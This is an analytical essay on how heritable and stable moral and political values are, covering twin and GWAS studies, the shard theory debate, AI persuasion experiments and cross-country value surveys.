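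Personality is a simpler case. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) drew on between 611,037 and 1.14 million people per trait and identified 1,260 variants associated with the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). Family background hardly distorted the associations, and there was little sign that partners choose each other for personality. Common variants explained only 9.3% to 13.3% of the differences between people, assuming questionnaires of typical reliability. That is a quarter to a third of the 40% that *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites from an earlier review of family, twin and adoption studies. Effects that depend on combinations of variants could explain part of the gap, because twin estimates include them and these DNA-based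 estimates mostly don't.

Political attitudes have more in common with education than with personality. Couples resemble each other strongly in both political attitudes and education, and families and regions have their own political traditions. The average twin estimate for ideology is .40. Half of that would be .20, and stratification or partner choice could have inflated even that figure. But partner choice also makes the twin average too low. The large studies described here concentrated on health, personality and schooling, so the heritability of ideology remains uncertain by a factor of two or more. Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues studied unrelated people, though, so their result doesn't depend on the equal environments assumption, and it would be hard to reconcile with a heritability of zero.

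### What people might inherit

Income tax is too recent for people to have evolved opinions about it. Any genetic effect on those opinions must go through some other trait, which geneticists call an endophenotype.

Genes may influence values through personality. Someone who enjoys novelty, for example, may be more likely to welcome immigration than someone who distrusts strangers. Kleppesto and colleagues' study of Norwegian twins is consistent with this, because it found that authoritarianism and social dominance shared genetic influences with low trust. But shared genetic influences don't show that one trait causes the other. Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi argued in 2012 that the same genes affect both personality and political attitudes, and that personality doesn't cause the attitudes.

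Cognitive ability might incline people towards particular conclusions, as the results of Edwards and colleagues suggest, or it might help them work out which policies fit their existing leanings. Kalmoe and Johnson's study of political knowledge, *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (2021), supports the second possibility, since conservatism was far more heritable among the best-informed twins than in the whole sample, where its heritability was 57%. Political knowledge is also heritable, so the same genes might make people both better informed and more consistent.

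Genes could plausibly influence attitudes about sex and purity through disgust. Twin studies find that people differ in disgust partly for genetic reasons, and people who are easily disgusted tend to be more socially conservative. In the experiment in *Disgust and the Politics of Sex*, participants exposed to a foul smell gave more conservative answers about sex and gay marriage than those who weren't. But the exposure was brief, so the experiment can't show that a lifelong tendency to feel disgust has the same effect.

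Disgust at contamination may help to explain views on sex, but it probably doesn't explain a genetic conservatism that covers everything from abortion to immigration. If disgust made people wary of both sexual freedom and foreigners, the same genes should push both attitudes to the right. *It's the end of ideology as we know it* (2012) separated the genetic and environmental links between attitudes, and found that the genetic links joined liberal views on sex and reproduction to conservative views on punishment, defence and immigration. The familiar packages of left and right came from the social environment, which the paper calls "a cultural veneer".

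The last path is the active gene-environment correlation described earlier, in which people choose their surroundings partly because of their genes. For example, a studious young woman might take on the politics of her university friends, while her less studious twin brother takes on those of his workmates. The difference in their politics could have been reversed if she had gone to a different university or he had worked somewhere else.

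### When the same genes lead to opposite opinions

The political scientist Rafael Ahlskog found a case in which the direction of a genetic effect depends on upbringing. Petrova (2026), in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left or right*, describes his study, which compared Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958. The twins had answered 12 questions about economic policy, on topics such as taxes, welfare and regulation. Ahlskog measured their childhood class by comparing their parents' income and education with those of other adults in the same parish.

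On average, the polygenic score for cognitive performance had no effect on economic views. But in poorer families, the twin with the higher score tended to be further to the left, and in affluent families, further to the right. The pattern persisted after Ahlskog controlled for the twins' income and education as adults.

Ahlskog's explanation is that working out who gains from a complicated set of taxes and benefits takes effort. People who find this easier are better at identifying the policies that serve their class, and people form their idea of which class they belong to when young. If so, a miner's clever child and a factory owner's clever child each want policies that benefit the class they grew up in, and they would hold each other's opinions if the hospital had swapped them at birth. Their views on tax are partly genetic, but neither child inherited a belief in equality or free markets.

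Another possibility is that quick learners absorb more of their parents' politics. Ahlskog ran a relevant test using questions on social issues such as immigration, criminal justice and animal rights. A higher score went with less conservative social views in rich and poor families alike. If quick learners were just copying their parents, we would expect the effect on these issues to vary with class too, at least if richer and poorer parents disagreed about them.

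The genetic effect on social attitudes goes in the same direction in every class, so it might involve a value or it might work through schooling. Ahlskog's argument about self-interest therefore doesn't extend to abortion or sexual morality. The argument is also based on a generation that grew up while Sweden was building its welfare state, when class dominated politics. In American data from around 2017, Edwards and colleagues found that higher cognitive scores went with less fiscal conservatism on average. Earlier studies had usually linked intelligence to more fiscal conservatism, and Edwards thinks the relationship may depend on time and place.

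An effect like Ahlskog's could also widen the gap between twin and DNA estimates. Suppose, in an invented population, that half the families are affluent (class = +1) and half are poor (class = −1), and that

opinion = b × class × score + other influences

with opinion and score both scaled to have a variance of 1. The average effect of the score is zero, so a GWAS that ignores class would find nothing. Twins in one family have the same class. Identical twins also have the same score, so this term adds b² to their correlation, while for fraternal twins, who share half of the genetic differences, it adds ½b². Twice the difference is b², which the twin formula counts as heritability. With b = .3, a twin study would attribute 9% of the differences in opinion to genes, and an ordinary GWAS would miss all of it.

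### Shard theory and its critic

In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory, an account of how humans form values that they hoped would help with forming values in AI. According to the theory, genes supply some crude reward circuitry, such as pleasure in sweet food, while most of the brain starts out nearly random and has to learn. In this account, values are learned habits of thought, or "shards", that past rewards have strengthened in particular situations.

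One argument for this is that the genome can't wire fear directly to the concept of death, because the concept presumably forms in somewhat different neurons in different people, and small children don't have it at all. If people are afraid of death, they must have acquired the fear less directly.

Miller replied that shard theory was close to a blank slate theory and that behaviour genetics had already refuted it. Even abstract moral, religious and political values are moderately heritable. Heritability also often rises with age, and for intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thought it should fall if genes set up the reward system before birth and experience did the rest. Genetic differences also affect wiring throughout the brain, including the cortex, which shard theory treats as mostly learned. Miller thought the argument about death would also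 rule out the evolution of spines, since the genome has no way to inspect a finished spine either. Spines evolved because genes that happened to build better ones spread.

Pope and Turner were surprised to be called blank slate theorists. They replied that shard theory is about how genes can influence values, and is compatible with almost any heritability short of extreme genetic determinism. One of them guessed that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. They said their point about death limits which mechanisms are possible, just as chemistry limits what can happen inside a cell.

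Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, explained how learned values could be heritable. Suppose Alice inherits a reward system that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she never hears them as a child and so isn't an authoritarian. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, comes across the arguments, and finds them appealing. Her genes have affected her values, but only through learning. This would also explain why heritability can rise with age.

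Byrnes also argued that there isn't a separate gene for each thing a person likes. Someone may like a brand of chocolate, a particular river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things, but there are not 5,000 genes for them. There may well be genes that affect taste, and others that affect a sense of beauty. Byrnes accepted that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is innate, but thought that it only makes certain kinds of pattern easier to learn in certain places.

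These replies seem right about heritability. If people inherit slightly different rewards and then learn from them, identical twins will end up with more similar values than fraternal twins, as twin studies find. One reader of Miller's essay, who also thought that values are largely genetic, similarly objected that heritability couldn't support Miller's inference from it. Better evidence would come from identical twins raised in very different cultures. If they reached the same specific convictions, that would be strong evidence against shard theory. If they shared only a general leaning, such as devoutness, but attached it to different beliefs, that would fit learning from inherited rewards. The evidence on religion mentioned earlier looks more like the second outcome.

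Miller argued more convincingly in a later reply that shard theory starts from what the genome can "hard-wire" and neglects what human motives evolved to do. Evolution may have supplied many specialised rewards, such as rewards for protecting kin or detecting cheats, rather than a few crude ones. Byrnes agreed that the reward circuitry is probably intricate. Twin studies can't settle how intricate it is, because heritability leaves out whatever everybody shares.

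Who was right about the label matters less for the diversity argument. Both sides accept that values are partly heritable. But if Byrnes is right, Alice's authoritarianism depends on both her genes and the arguments she encounters, so premise 3, that such differences would survive upbringing and information, doesn't follow from premise 2.

### Could an AI read values from a genome?

Miller also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would have their DNA tested within a decade or two, and that AI systems might ask users for the results, perhaps in exchange for a discount. The systems could then use polygenic scores to predict a user's values "to some degree", before they had any other information about that person.

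How well this could work depends on the correlation (r) between the score and the trait, which is the square root of the share of variance explained. A score that explains 2% of the variance has a correlation of .14. The spread (standard deviation) of people's actual trait levels around the prediction is √(1 − r²) of the original spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the last column of the table gives the chance of correctly guessing which of two strangers is higher on the trait, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

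| What the AI knows | Correlation with the trait | Spread that remains | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score explaining 2% of the variance | .14 | 99% | 55% |
| A score explaining 13.3%, the most that common variants explain for any Big Five trait | .36 | 93% | 62% |
| An identical twin's answers (r = .62) | .62 | 78% | 71% |
| The person's own answers on ideology two years earlier | .72 | 69% | 76% |

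The first row is realistic. *Predicting educational achievement from DNA* (Selzam, Krapohl and colleagues, 2016) reports that an early DNA-based score for education, drawn from 127,000 people, explained 2% of the differences in years of schooling. A newer score, drawn from 329,000 people, explained up to 4%, and up to 9% of the differences in achievement at age 16. Scores for values could improve in the same way if enough people gave their DNA and answered questions about their values. But no such score can explain more of the differences in a trait than its heritability. With a heritability of .40, even a perfect score would correlate with the trait at only .63, which is about as accurate as asking the person's identical twin.

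Even where polygenic scores have improved, they predict individual outcomes poorly. Morris, Davies and Davey Smith (2020), in *Can education be personalised using pupils’ genetic data?*, found that the scores of high and low achievers overlapped so much that they were of little use for predicting any one pupil's achievement. Janssens (2020), in *It is time to get real when trying to predict educational performance*, notes that family background and earlier school results were better predictors. Similarly, an AI can ask its user about abortion or taxes, and one honest answer would probably be more informative about the user's views than their genome.

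Weak scores can still be useful for large groups. With a correlation of .14, the tenth of people with the highest scores would differ from the lowest tenth by about half a standard deviation on the trait, on average, which could interest a political campaign with a list of millions of people. For an individual, a mismatch between predicted and stated values would usually be prediction error, which weakens Miller's further suggestion that such a mismatch might reveal which values are authentic.

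Predictions would also be worse for most of humanity. *Lottery, luck, or legacy* notes that almost all GWAS participants have been relatively wealthy people of European ancestry in Europe or the United States. Genetic scores usually lose accuracy in populations with a different ancestry, and they can also fail when only the environment differs. An AI that learned from Ahlskog's affluent Swedes that a high genetic score for cognition goes with right-wing economic views would adjust its predictions in the wrong direction for a miner's daughter from the same parish.

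## Whether heritable values can change

Premise 3 of the diversity argument is that genetic differences in values would survive upbringing, information and reflection. A heritability estimate doesn't show this, because it describes one population at one time, though people sometimes treat such persistence as part of what "heritable" means. Whether values last depends on three questions. The first is whether people keep their rank, so that a woman who is more traditional than her neighbours at 30 is still more traditional than they are at 60. The second is whether the average changes, which can happen while everyone's rank stays the same. The third is whether an intervention, such as longer schooling, could change the values of people who would otherwise have kept them. Heritable values could still change, and values that last for decades may do so only because nothing happened to change them.

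### If everyone shifts

Suppose a scale of traditional values has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and twins correlate at .62 and .45, as in the earlier invented example. Then every member of the population moves up by one standard deviation. A pair of identical twins who scored 60 and 58 now score 70 and 68. The correlation between twins is

r = average of (twin 1 − mean) × (twin 2 − mean) ÷ variance

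Before the shift, this pair contributed (60 − 50) × (58 − 50) = 80 to the average. Afterwards the mean is 60, so it contributes (70 − 60) × (68 − 60) = 80. The other pairs' contributions don't change either, and the variance is still 100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 |
| Identical-twin correlation | .62 | .62 |
| Fraternal-twin correlation | .45 | .45 |
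| Heritability (classic formula) | .34 | .34 |
| People scoring above 60 | 16% | 50% |

If people who score above 60 support some law, support for it has gone from 16% to half the population, and a twin study would detect neither the change nor its cause. Despite its name, shared environment covers only what makes some families differ from others, so it leaves out an influence that affects everyone equally.

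### Whether people keep their rank

Researchers measure the stability of people's ranks by correlating their scores on two occasions. *Authoritarianism as a personality trait* reports a correlation of .74 over 15 years in a community sample of twins. Lewis and Bates (2017), in *The temporal stability of in-group favoritism is mostly attributable to genetic factors*, found one of .67 over ten years for people's preference for their own racial, ethnic or religious group. With correlations like these, if we pick two people at random, the one who scored higher at first will still score higher about three times in four. (The retest correlations for moral foundations were much lower, partly because the questionnaires were poor.)

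Lewis and Bates attributed 74% of the stability to genes, or about .50 of the .67. Changes in favouritism came almost entirely from the non-shared environment.

Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*, followed 2,471 Danish twins for ten years. According to Dolan (2024), in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, the twins were born between 1970 and 1989 and answered questions in 2009, 2012 and 2019. The questions on social ideology covered topics such as crime, homosexuality and national customs, and those on economic ideology covered taxes, inequality and social reforms. The researchers used a latent growth model, which estimates a starting level and a rate of change for each person. This let them estimate how much genes and environment explained the differences between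 people in each.

Among adult Danes, genes and environment both helped explain why people's ideology stayed stable, but only environment explained why some people changed more than others. For social ideology, this was the shared environment alone, while for economic ideology it was both the shared and non-shared environment.

The finding that genes don't affect change is less certain than the finding that they affect starting levels. Three surveys give only a rough estimate of how fast each person is changing, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Also, the youngest twins were about 20 at the start. If genetic differences in conservatism appear around that age, as some earlier studies suggest, genes must affect change in the years just before or after it.

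The two ten-year studies also differ on which kind of environment matters. Part of the reason may be that Lewis and Bates surveyed people only twice, so careless answers in either survey would look like change and count as non-shared environment. In the Danish study, the twins in each pair are the same age, so if people in their twenties changed differently from people in their thirties, the difference would look like shared environment unless the model allowed for age.

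Results over shorter periods are mixed too. Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues, in *Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations*, compared Danish and American twins over three to four years. Genes contributed to the stability of social ideology in both countries, but to the stability of economic ideology only in America.

The best long-term evidence on basic values comes from panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, rather than from twin studies. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* used two German panels to follow Schwartz's values from 1999 to 2017. People mostly kept their rank relative to others, yet about 45% of the variation in scores was within individuals rather than between them. Differences in people's long-term trends explained only about 5%. Much of the rest may be temporary mood or measurement error, so the 45% doesn't mean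 that people replaced nearly half their values.

### Attitudes to same-sex relationships

American opinion on same-sex relationships is probably the best-measured case of rapid moral change. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, analysed the answers of 39,772 people to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The share who thought that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" was 11.8% in 1973, 13.6% in 1990 and 58.3% in 2018. Sexual morality is among the more heritable attitudes in twin studies, but gene frequencies can't change nearly enough in 28 years to explain the rise after 1990.

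An average can move because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views come of age (cohort replacement). To separate the two, Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated how acceptance changed over time among people born in the same year, and how it differed by year of birth among people surveyed at the same time. Their estimates, in percentage points, were:

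| Period | Change within birth cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Until 1991, change within cohorts and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones almost cancelled out, so opinion looked static although each new generation was more accepting than the last. After that, both increased acceptance. Over the whole 45 years, change within cohorts accounted for 57.9% of the rise and replacement for 37.0%, with a small remainder because the method is approximate.

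The survey mostly interviews new people each time, so change within a cohort is only indirect evidence of change within individuals. The method also can't fully separate the effects of age from those of generation and period. Panel data help because they follow the same people over time. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 items that the General Social Survey put to the same people more than once between 2006 and 2014. The answers fitted a model of settled dispositions, in which people vary around a fixed position, somewhat better than one in which they keep updating their beliefs. Kranjac and Wagmiller note that attitudes to gay men and lesbians were an important exception.

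This case shows that such change is possible, but not that it is common. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 survey items in eight countries. They found that change in opinions on sensitive subjects seems to come more from younger generations replacing older ones than change in other opinions does. *Sexual morality* reports that Americans' condemnation of extramarital sex has barely moved in over 50 years. However, *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that short panel surveys miss lasting changes that follow major transitions in people's lives, and uses six long-running panels to look for them.

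The trend has also partly reversed. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2001, 71% in 2022 and 62% in May 2026. Among Republicans the figure fell 21 points after 2022, to 35%, while among Democrats it hardly changed and is now 81%. The gap between the parties grew from about 25 points to 46 in four years. People's genes did not change in that time, though some people may have switched parties rather than changed their views. The size of a moral disagreement can evidently depend on the political climate.

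### Differences between old and young

Older people put more weight on authority and tradition than younger people do, which may mean that people's values shift as they age. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, gave the revised moral foundations questionnaire to about 2,500 British and American adults. Binding concerns, which in this version include proportionality, were stronger at older ages, with an expected gap of 0.78 standard deviations between an 18-year-old and an 80-year-old. Concern for equality was weaker among older people, and care was about the same at every age.

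The researchers suggest that parenthood and work may teach people to value stability, but they acknowledge that their data can't show this. They surveyed each person once, so they can't tell whether 80-year-olds answered as they did because of their age or because they grew up in the 1950s. The survey would give the same result if nobody's values changed after 18 and each generation cared a little less about authority than the one before.

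Such surveys can even suggest the wrong direction of change. Each generation of Americans had become much more accepting of same-sex relationships as it got older, but in 2018 older people were still less accepting than younger people. Someone who compared age groups that year might have concluded that acceptance falls with age. To separate ageing from generation, Zakharin and Bates recommend following several generations over time.

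### Whether education changes people

University graduates tend to score lower on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) than people who left education earlier. If education is the cause, a government could change people's values by expanding it. But graduates also tend to differ from those people in family background and in the genetic variants they carry.

Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*, tried to separate these explanations with data on 1,264 Norwegian twins. If one identical twin went to university and the other didn't, neither genes nor a shared upbringing can explain why the graduate is less authoritarian. The researchers combined such comparisons with data from fraternal twins and attributed 25% of the association to genes and 47% to the shared environment, which left 28% unexplained by either.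 For example, if graduates scored 10 points lower than other people, genes and upbringing would account for 7.2 points, and education could account for the other 2.8.

The remainder includes any effect of education, but also the effect of anything else that differed between the twins and influenced both their schooling and their politics, such as an illness at 17. The researchers found no evidence that education affects politics by raising people's social status later in life. Childhood status, as the twins remembered it, accounted for about a third of the shared-environment part. Petrova (2026), in *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs*, adds that the genetic part was not statistically significant on its own and that the twins were between 55 and 70, so their schooling may have differed from a student's today.

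Other Scandinavian twin studies disagree about what education changes. In Denmark, Hebbelstrup, Weinschenk and colleagues found an effect only on economic views in *Educational attainment has a causal effect on economic, but not social ideology*, although RWA has more in common with social ideology. *It matters what and where we measure* repeated the analysis with Swedish twins and got markedly different results, which also depended on the questions used to measure each kind of ideology. Education may well make people somewhat less authoritarian, but the effect is probably much smaller than the gap in authoritarianism between graduates and everyone else.

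Any such effect would also complicate premise 3. Genes influence how long people stay in education, so if education reduces authoritarianism, some of the genetic differences in authoritarianism arise through education. Those differences could shrink if everyone had the same schooling.

### Persuasion by AI

Persuasion experiments can test an intervention directly because researchers decide who hears which argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

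Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. People's opinions could therefore change, even though covert argument had little effect on them. The researchers stress that in ordinary life a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

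This is weak evidence about basic values, because an opinion on a policy also depends on beliefs about what the policy will do. Suppose a woman supports a higher minimum wage because she cares about poor people, and a chatbot convinces her that many of them would lose their jobs. She may turn against the policy because she still cares about poor people. Many people also hold their opinions on economic policy only loosely, as the American twins' inconsistent answers on property tax suggest. To show that a conversation had changed a value, researchers would need to find a lasting shift in people's answers to a values questionnaire and in their opinions on other issues that depend on the same value.

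The same doubt applies to the change in attitudes to same-sex relationships. Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that attitudes changed partly because public debate moved from religion and morality to civil rights. Some people may have applied their existing belief in equal treatment to a group they had previously left out.

### How much of premise 3 survives

Adults' relative positions can fairly be called "stable". Over 10 to 15 years in a rich democracy, people mostly keep their rank on authoritarianism, in-group favouritism and basic values, and genes are part of the reason, at least for favouritism and political ideology. That supports premise 3 only for people whose surroundings stay roughly the same. These studies followed adults, so they can't show that the differences would survive a different upbringing. Whether the differences would survive reflection is a separate question.

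Disagreement can also change while the differences between people stay the same. Suppose answers about same-sex relationships reflect an underlying level of acceptance that follows a bell curve with a constant spread. The rise from 11.8% to 58.3% in the share answering "not wrong at all" then means that the average American moved by about 1.4 standard deviations. If everyone moved equally, the differences between people, including the genetic ones, stayed the same size. Yet the chance that two random Americans would disagree about whether to give that answer rose from 21% to 49%. After another shift of the same size, about 95% would give it, and the chance of disagreement would fall to 10%.

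A population can therefore come to agree on a particular moral question while its members differ as much as ever on the underlying scale. The diversity argument depends on people continuing to disagree about what AI should do, and even a permanent genetic difference in values doesn't establish that they will.

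## Moral differences between populations

Almost all the twin and DNA evidence on values comes from a few rich countries, while the diversity argument is about all of humanity. Premise 1, that people differ in values that bear on what AI should do, would be easy to defend if populations with different histories had very different moralities. Researchers have looked for such differences in anthropologists' reports, moral dilemmas and surveys. They found that people everywhere approve of much the same things, but that countries differ widely on a few subjects, especially sex and religion.

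### Rules that recur

*Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict* (van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, 2024) describes a theory in which moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts seven kinds of rule because there are several such problems. People should help their families, because relatives share genes. They should be loyal to their group, because people can do things together that none of them could do alone, and they should return favours and punish those who don't. The other four rules let people settle disputes without fighting, by winning respect through bravery and generosity, deferring to those above them, dividing disputed goods fairly, and leaving alone what others already own.

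In 2019 Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory on ethnographies, the written reports of anthropologists who have lived among a people. They searched reports on 60 societies from around the world for passages showing whether people there considered each kind of behaviour good or bad. They found 962 such passages, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly, because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others. Even there, people were putting one of the seven rules (bravery) above another (property).

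This is strong evidence that hardly any society thinks it wrong to help relatives or return favours. It is weaker evidence that every society has all seven rules, since not every rule appears in the reports on every society, though anthropologists may have left some out. The researchers searched only for cooperative behaviour, so they could not have found disagreements about sex, food or worship.

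People can also share a way of judging and still reach opposite verdicts. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. If people everywhere defer to local authorities in this way, two villages may disagree about an act because their chiefs disagree about it.

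### Intentions and dilemmas

Societies differ in how much intention affects their moral judgments, though many philosophers have assumed that everyone treats a deliberate killing as much worse than an accident, as Western courts do. In 2016 Barrett and colleagues asked 322 people in ten societies to judge stories about wrongdoing. Eight were small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and two were Western. In some stories the person acted on purpose and in others by mistake, for example by taking someone else's bag. Intention mattered at least a little in every society, but it made a large difference in Los Angeles and hardly any on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

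Fijians may still be able to tell an accident from a crime. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some acts by their outcome alone. For example, a British motorist who didn't see a no-parking sign still has to pay the fine. Societies may differ mainly in how many acts they judge this way.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe people in Madagascar who believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, that innocent people may suffer for it, and that the whole community must repair the damage. Yet the same people understand that intentions matter for other wrongs, and even for incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that these people are considering both who is to blame and what incest would do to society. A questionnaire with one scale for "how bad"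 would mix the two, so some of the variation that Barrett and colleagues found may come from people answering different questions.

*Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that people in a farming community in Nicaragua readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several in hypothetical dilemmas. Responses to such dilemmas therefore don't cleanly separate rich, educated societies from others.

The largest study of moral dilemmas is the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website, from 233 countries and territories, made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. They generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

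The researchers then grouped 130 countries by the strength of these preferences and found three clusters. The "Western" cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the "Eastern" one many Asian and Muslim countries, and the "Southern" one mostly Latin America. Preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. Southern countries had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

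These results bear directly on premise 1, because visitors judged what a machine should do. But the visitors chose to take part, and most were young men with internet access, who may differ less between countries than older people do. Cluster analysis also sorts countries into groups even when they differ only in degree, so the three clusters don't show that there are three distinct moralities.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

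A difference between two national averages says little about two individuals. Suppose two equally large populations answer a questionnaire on traditional values. One has a mean of 50 and the other a mean of 55, and both have a standard deviation of 10, so the gap (d) is half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point, the two distributions overlap by

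2Φ(−d/2) = 2Φ(−0.25) ≈ 0.80, or 80%.

Each population's mean is a quarter of a standard deviation from the joint mean of 52.5. Measured in units of the variance within each population, the variance between the means is therefore 0.25², or 0.0625, and its share of the total is

0.0625 ÷ (1 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

The other 94% lies between people in the same population. Such a small gap can still change collective decisions. If everyone who scores above 52.5 supports a law, it has 60% support in one population and 40% in the other, so one democracy would pass the law and the other would reject it, even though their citizens' scores mostly overlap.

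*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared every pair of 60 countries on 22 measures of values, moral attitudes and trust, and found an average overlap of 84%. Groups that differed in age, sex, income or education overlapped by 96% or 97%, so country matters more than any of these.

Some differences are much larger than the average. On personal and sexual morality, which includes topics such as abortion and homosexuality, the most distant countries overlapped by only 6%. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, the mean was 1.63 in Pakistan and 6.69 in the Netherlands. On domestic violence, Rwanda and Sweden overlapped by 28%, though the average Rwandan also considered it more unjustifiable than justifiable.

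Other researchers calculate the share of variance that lies between countries. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, did so for 243 World Values Survey questions answered by 87,882 people in 59 countries. *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* gives shares for several moral measures in 67 countries, and *Personality traits across countries* provides a comparison with personality.

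| Subject | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Moral identity (how much being moral matters to a person's self-image) | 12% |
| Endorsement of the seven cooperative rules | about 10% |
| Science and technology | 9% |
| Moral circle (how widely a person's moral concern extends) | 4% |
| Personality traits, on average | 2% |

If 31% of the variance lay between two populations of equal size, their means would differ by about 1.3 standard deviations and their distributions would overlap by only 50%. Even so, no question in the study by Palikot and colleagues had more variance between countries than within them. People almost everywhere considered family important, while the importance of religion varied greatly between countries. Saucier and colleagues (2014) also found the largest differences in religion, family roles and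 ethnic nationalism, and moderate differences in moral foundations. Liberalism, the personality trait closest to a political value, was the only one with a between-country share above 5%.

Measurement error makes the reported shares of variance between countries too low. Careless answers largely cancel out in a national average but add to the differences between individuals. If 30% of the total variance were error, a reported share of 10% would correspond to a true share of about 14%, and most of the variation would still be within countries.

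Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion about basic values. In three surveys with different questionnaires, one covering 67 countries, they found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. People in all countries rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. The exception was conformity, the only kind of value that seemed as if it might belong more to national cultures than to individuals. Conformity is close to what the right-wing authoritarianism scale measures, so countries seem to differ most on the same kind of value that divides people within them.

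### Countries that have moved apart

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that countries' average answers moved apart on 27 of 40 World Values Survey questions between 1981 and 2022, although trade, television and the internet might be expected to make values more alike. The study used data from 406,185 people in 76 countries and measured how widely the countries' averages on each question were spread in each round of the survey.

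The spread of national averages grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. Divorce, suicide and abortion were the other three of the seven most divergent topics. In general, countries diverged most on questions that set individual freedom against obedience to the group. (Palikot and colleagues found little variation between countries in the qualities people want in children, but obedience is only one of those qualities.)

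Values in Australia and Pakistan, for example, have grown further apart. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the justifiability of divorce rose from .45 to .74 in Australia but only from .10 to .15 in Pakistan.

Wealth alone doesn't explain such gaps. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places, from .49 to .74 in Canada and from .29 to .44 in Hong Kong, but the gap between them grew by half. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that rising wealth may encourage individual freedom in the West but lead some other countries to reaffirm their own traditions. They also note that Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997.

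The first round of the survey covered far fewer countries than later rounds, so the increase of 141% may partly reflect which countries joined. But Jackson and Medvedev also found divergence among 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. This divergence occurred between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change afterwards. Neighbouring countries became more alike. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend.

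As with American opinion on same-sex relationships, these changes were much too fast to be genetic. Genes could still have contributed to the gaps that existed when the surveys began.

### Whether questionnaires measure the same thing

All these comparisons assume that people with the same values would give the same answers in Urdu as in Dutch. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and small failures can matter. Suppose a loyalty scale has six items rated from 1 to 5, and a translation makes one item sound milder, so respondents in one country rate it one point higher. Their average score rises by a sixth of a point. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the country appears 0.28 standard deviations more loyal, which is more than half of the gap in the earlier example, even though its people's values are the same.

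Atari and colleagues (2023) developed the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire using data from 25 populations. Care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity emerged as separate foundations across these populations. But the relationships among them varied, and different foundations were central in different populations.

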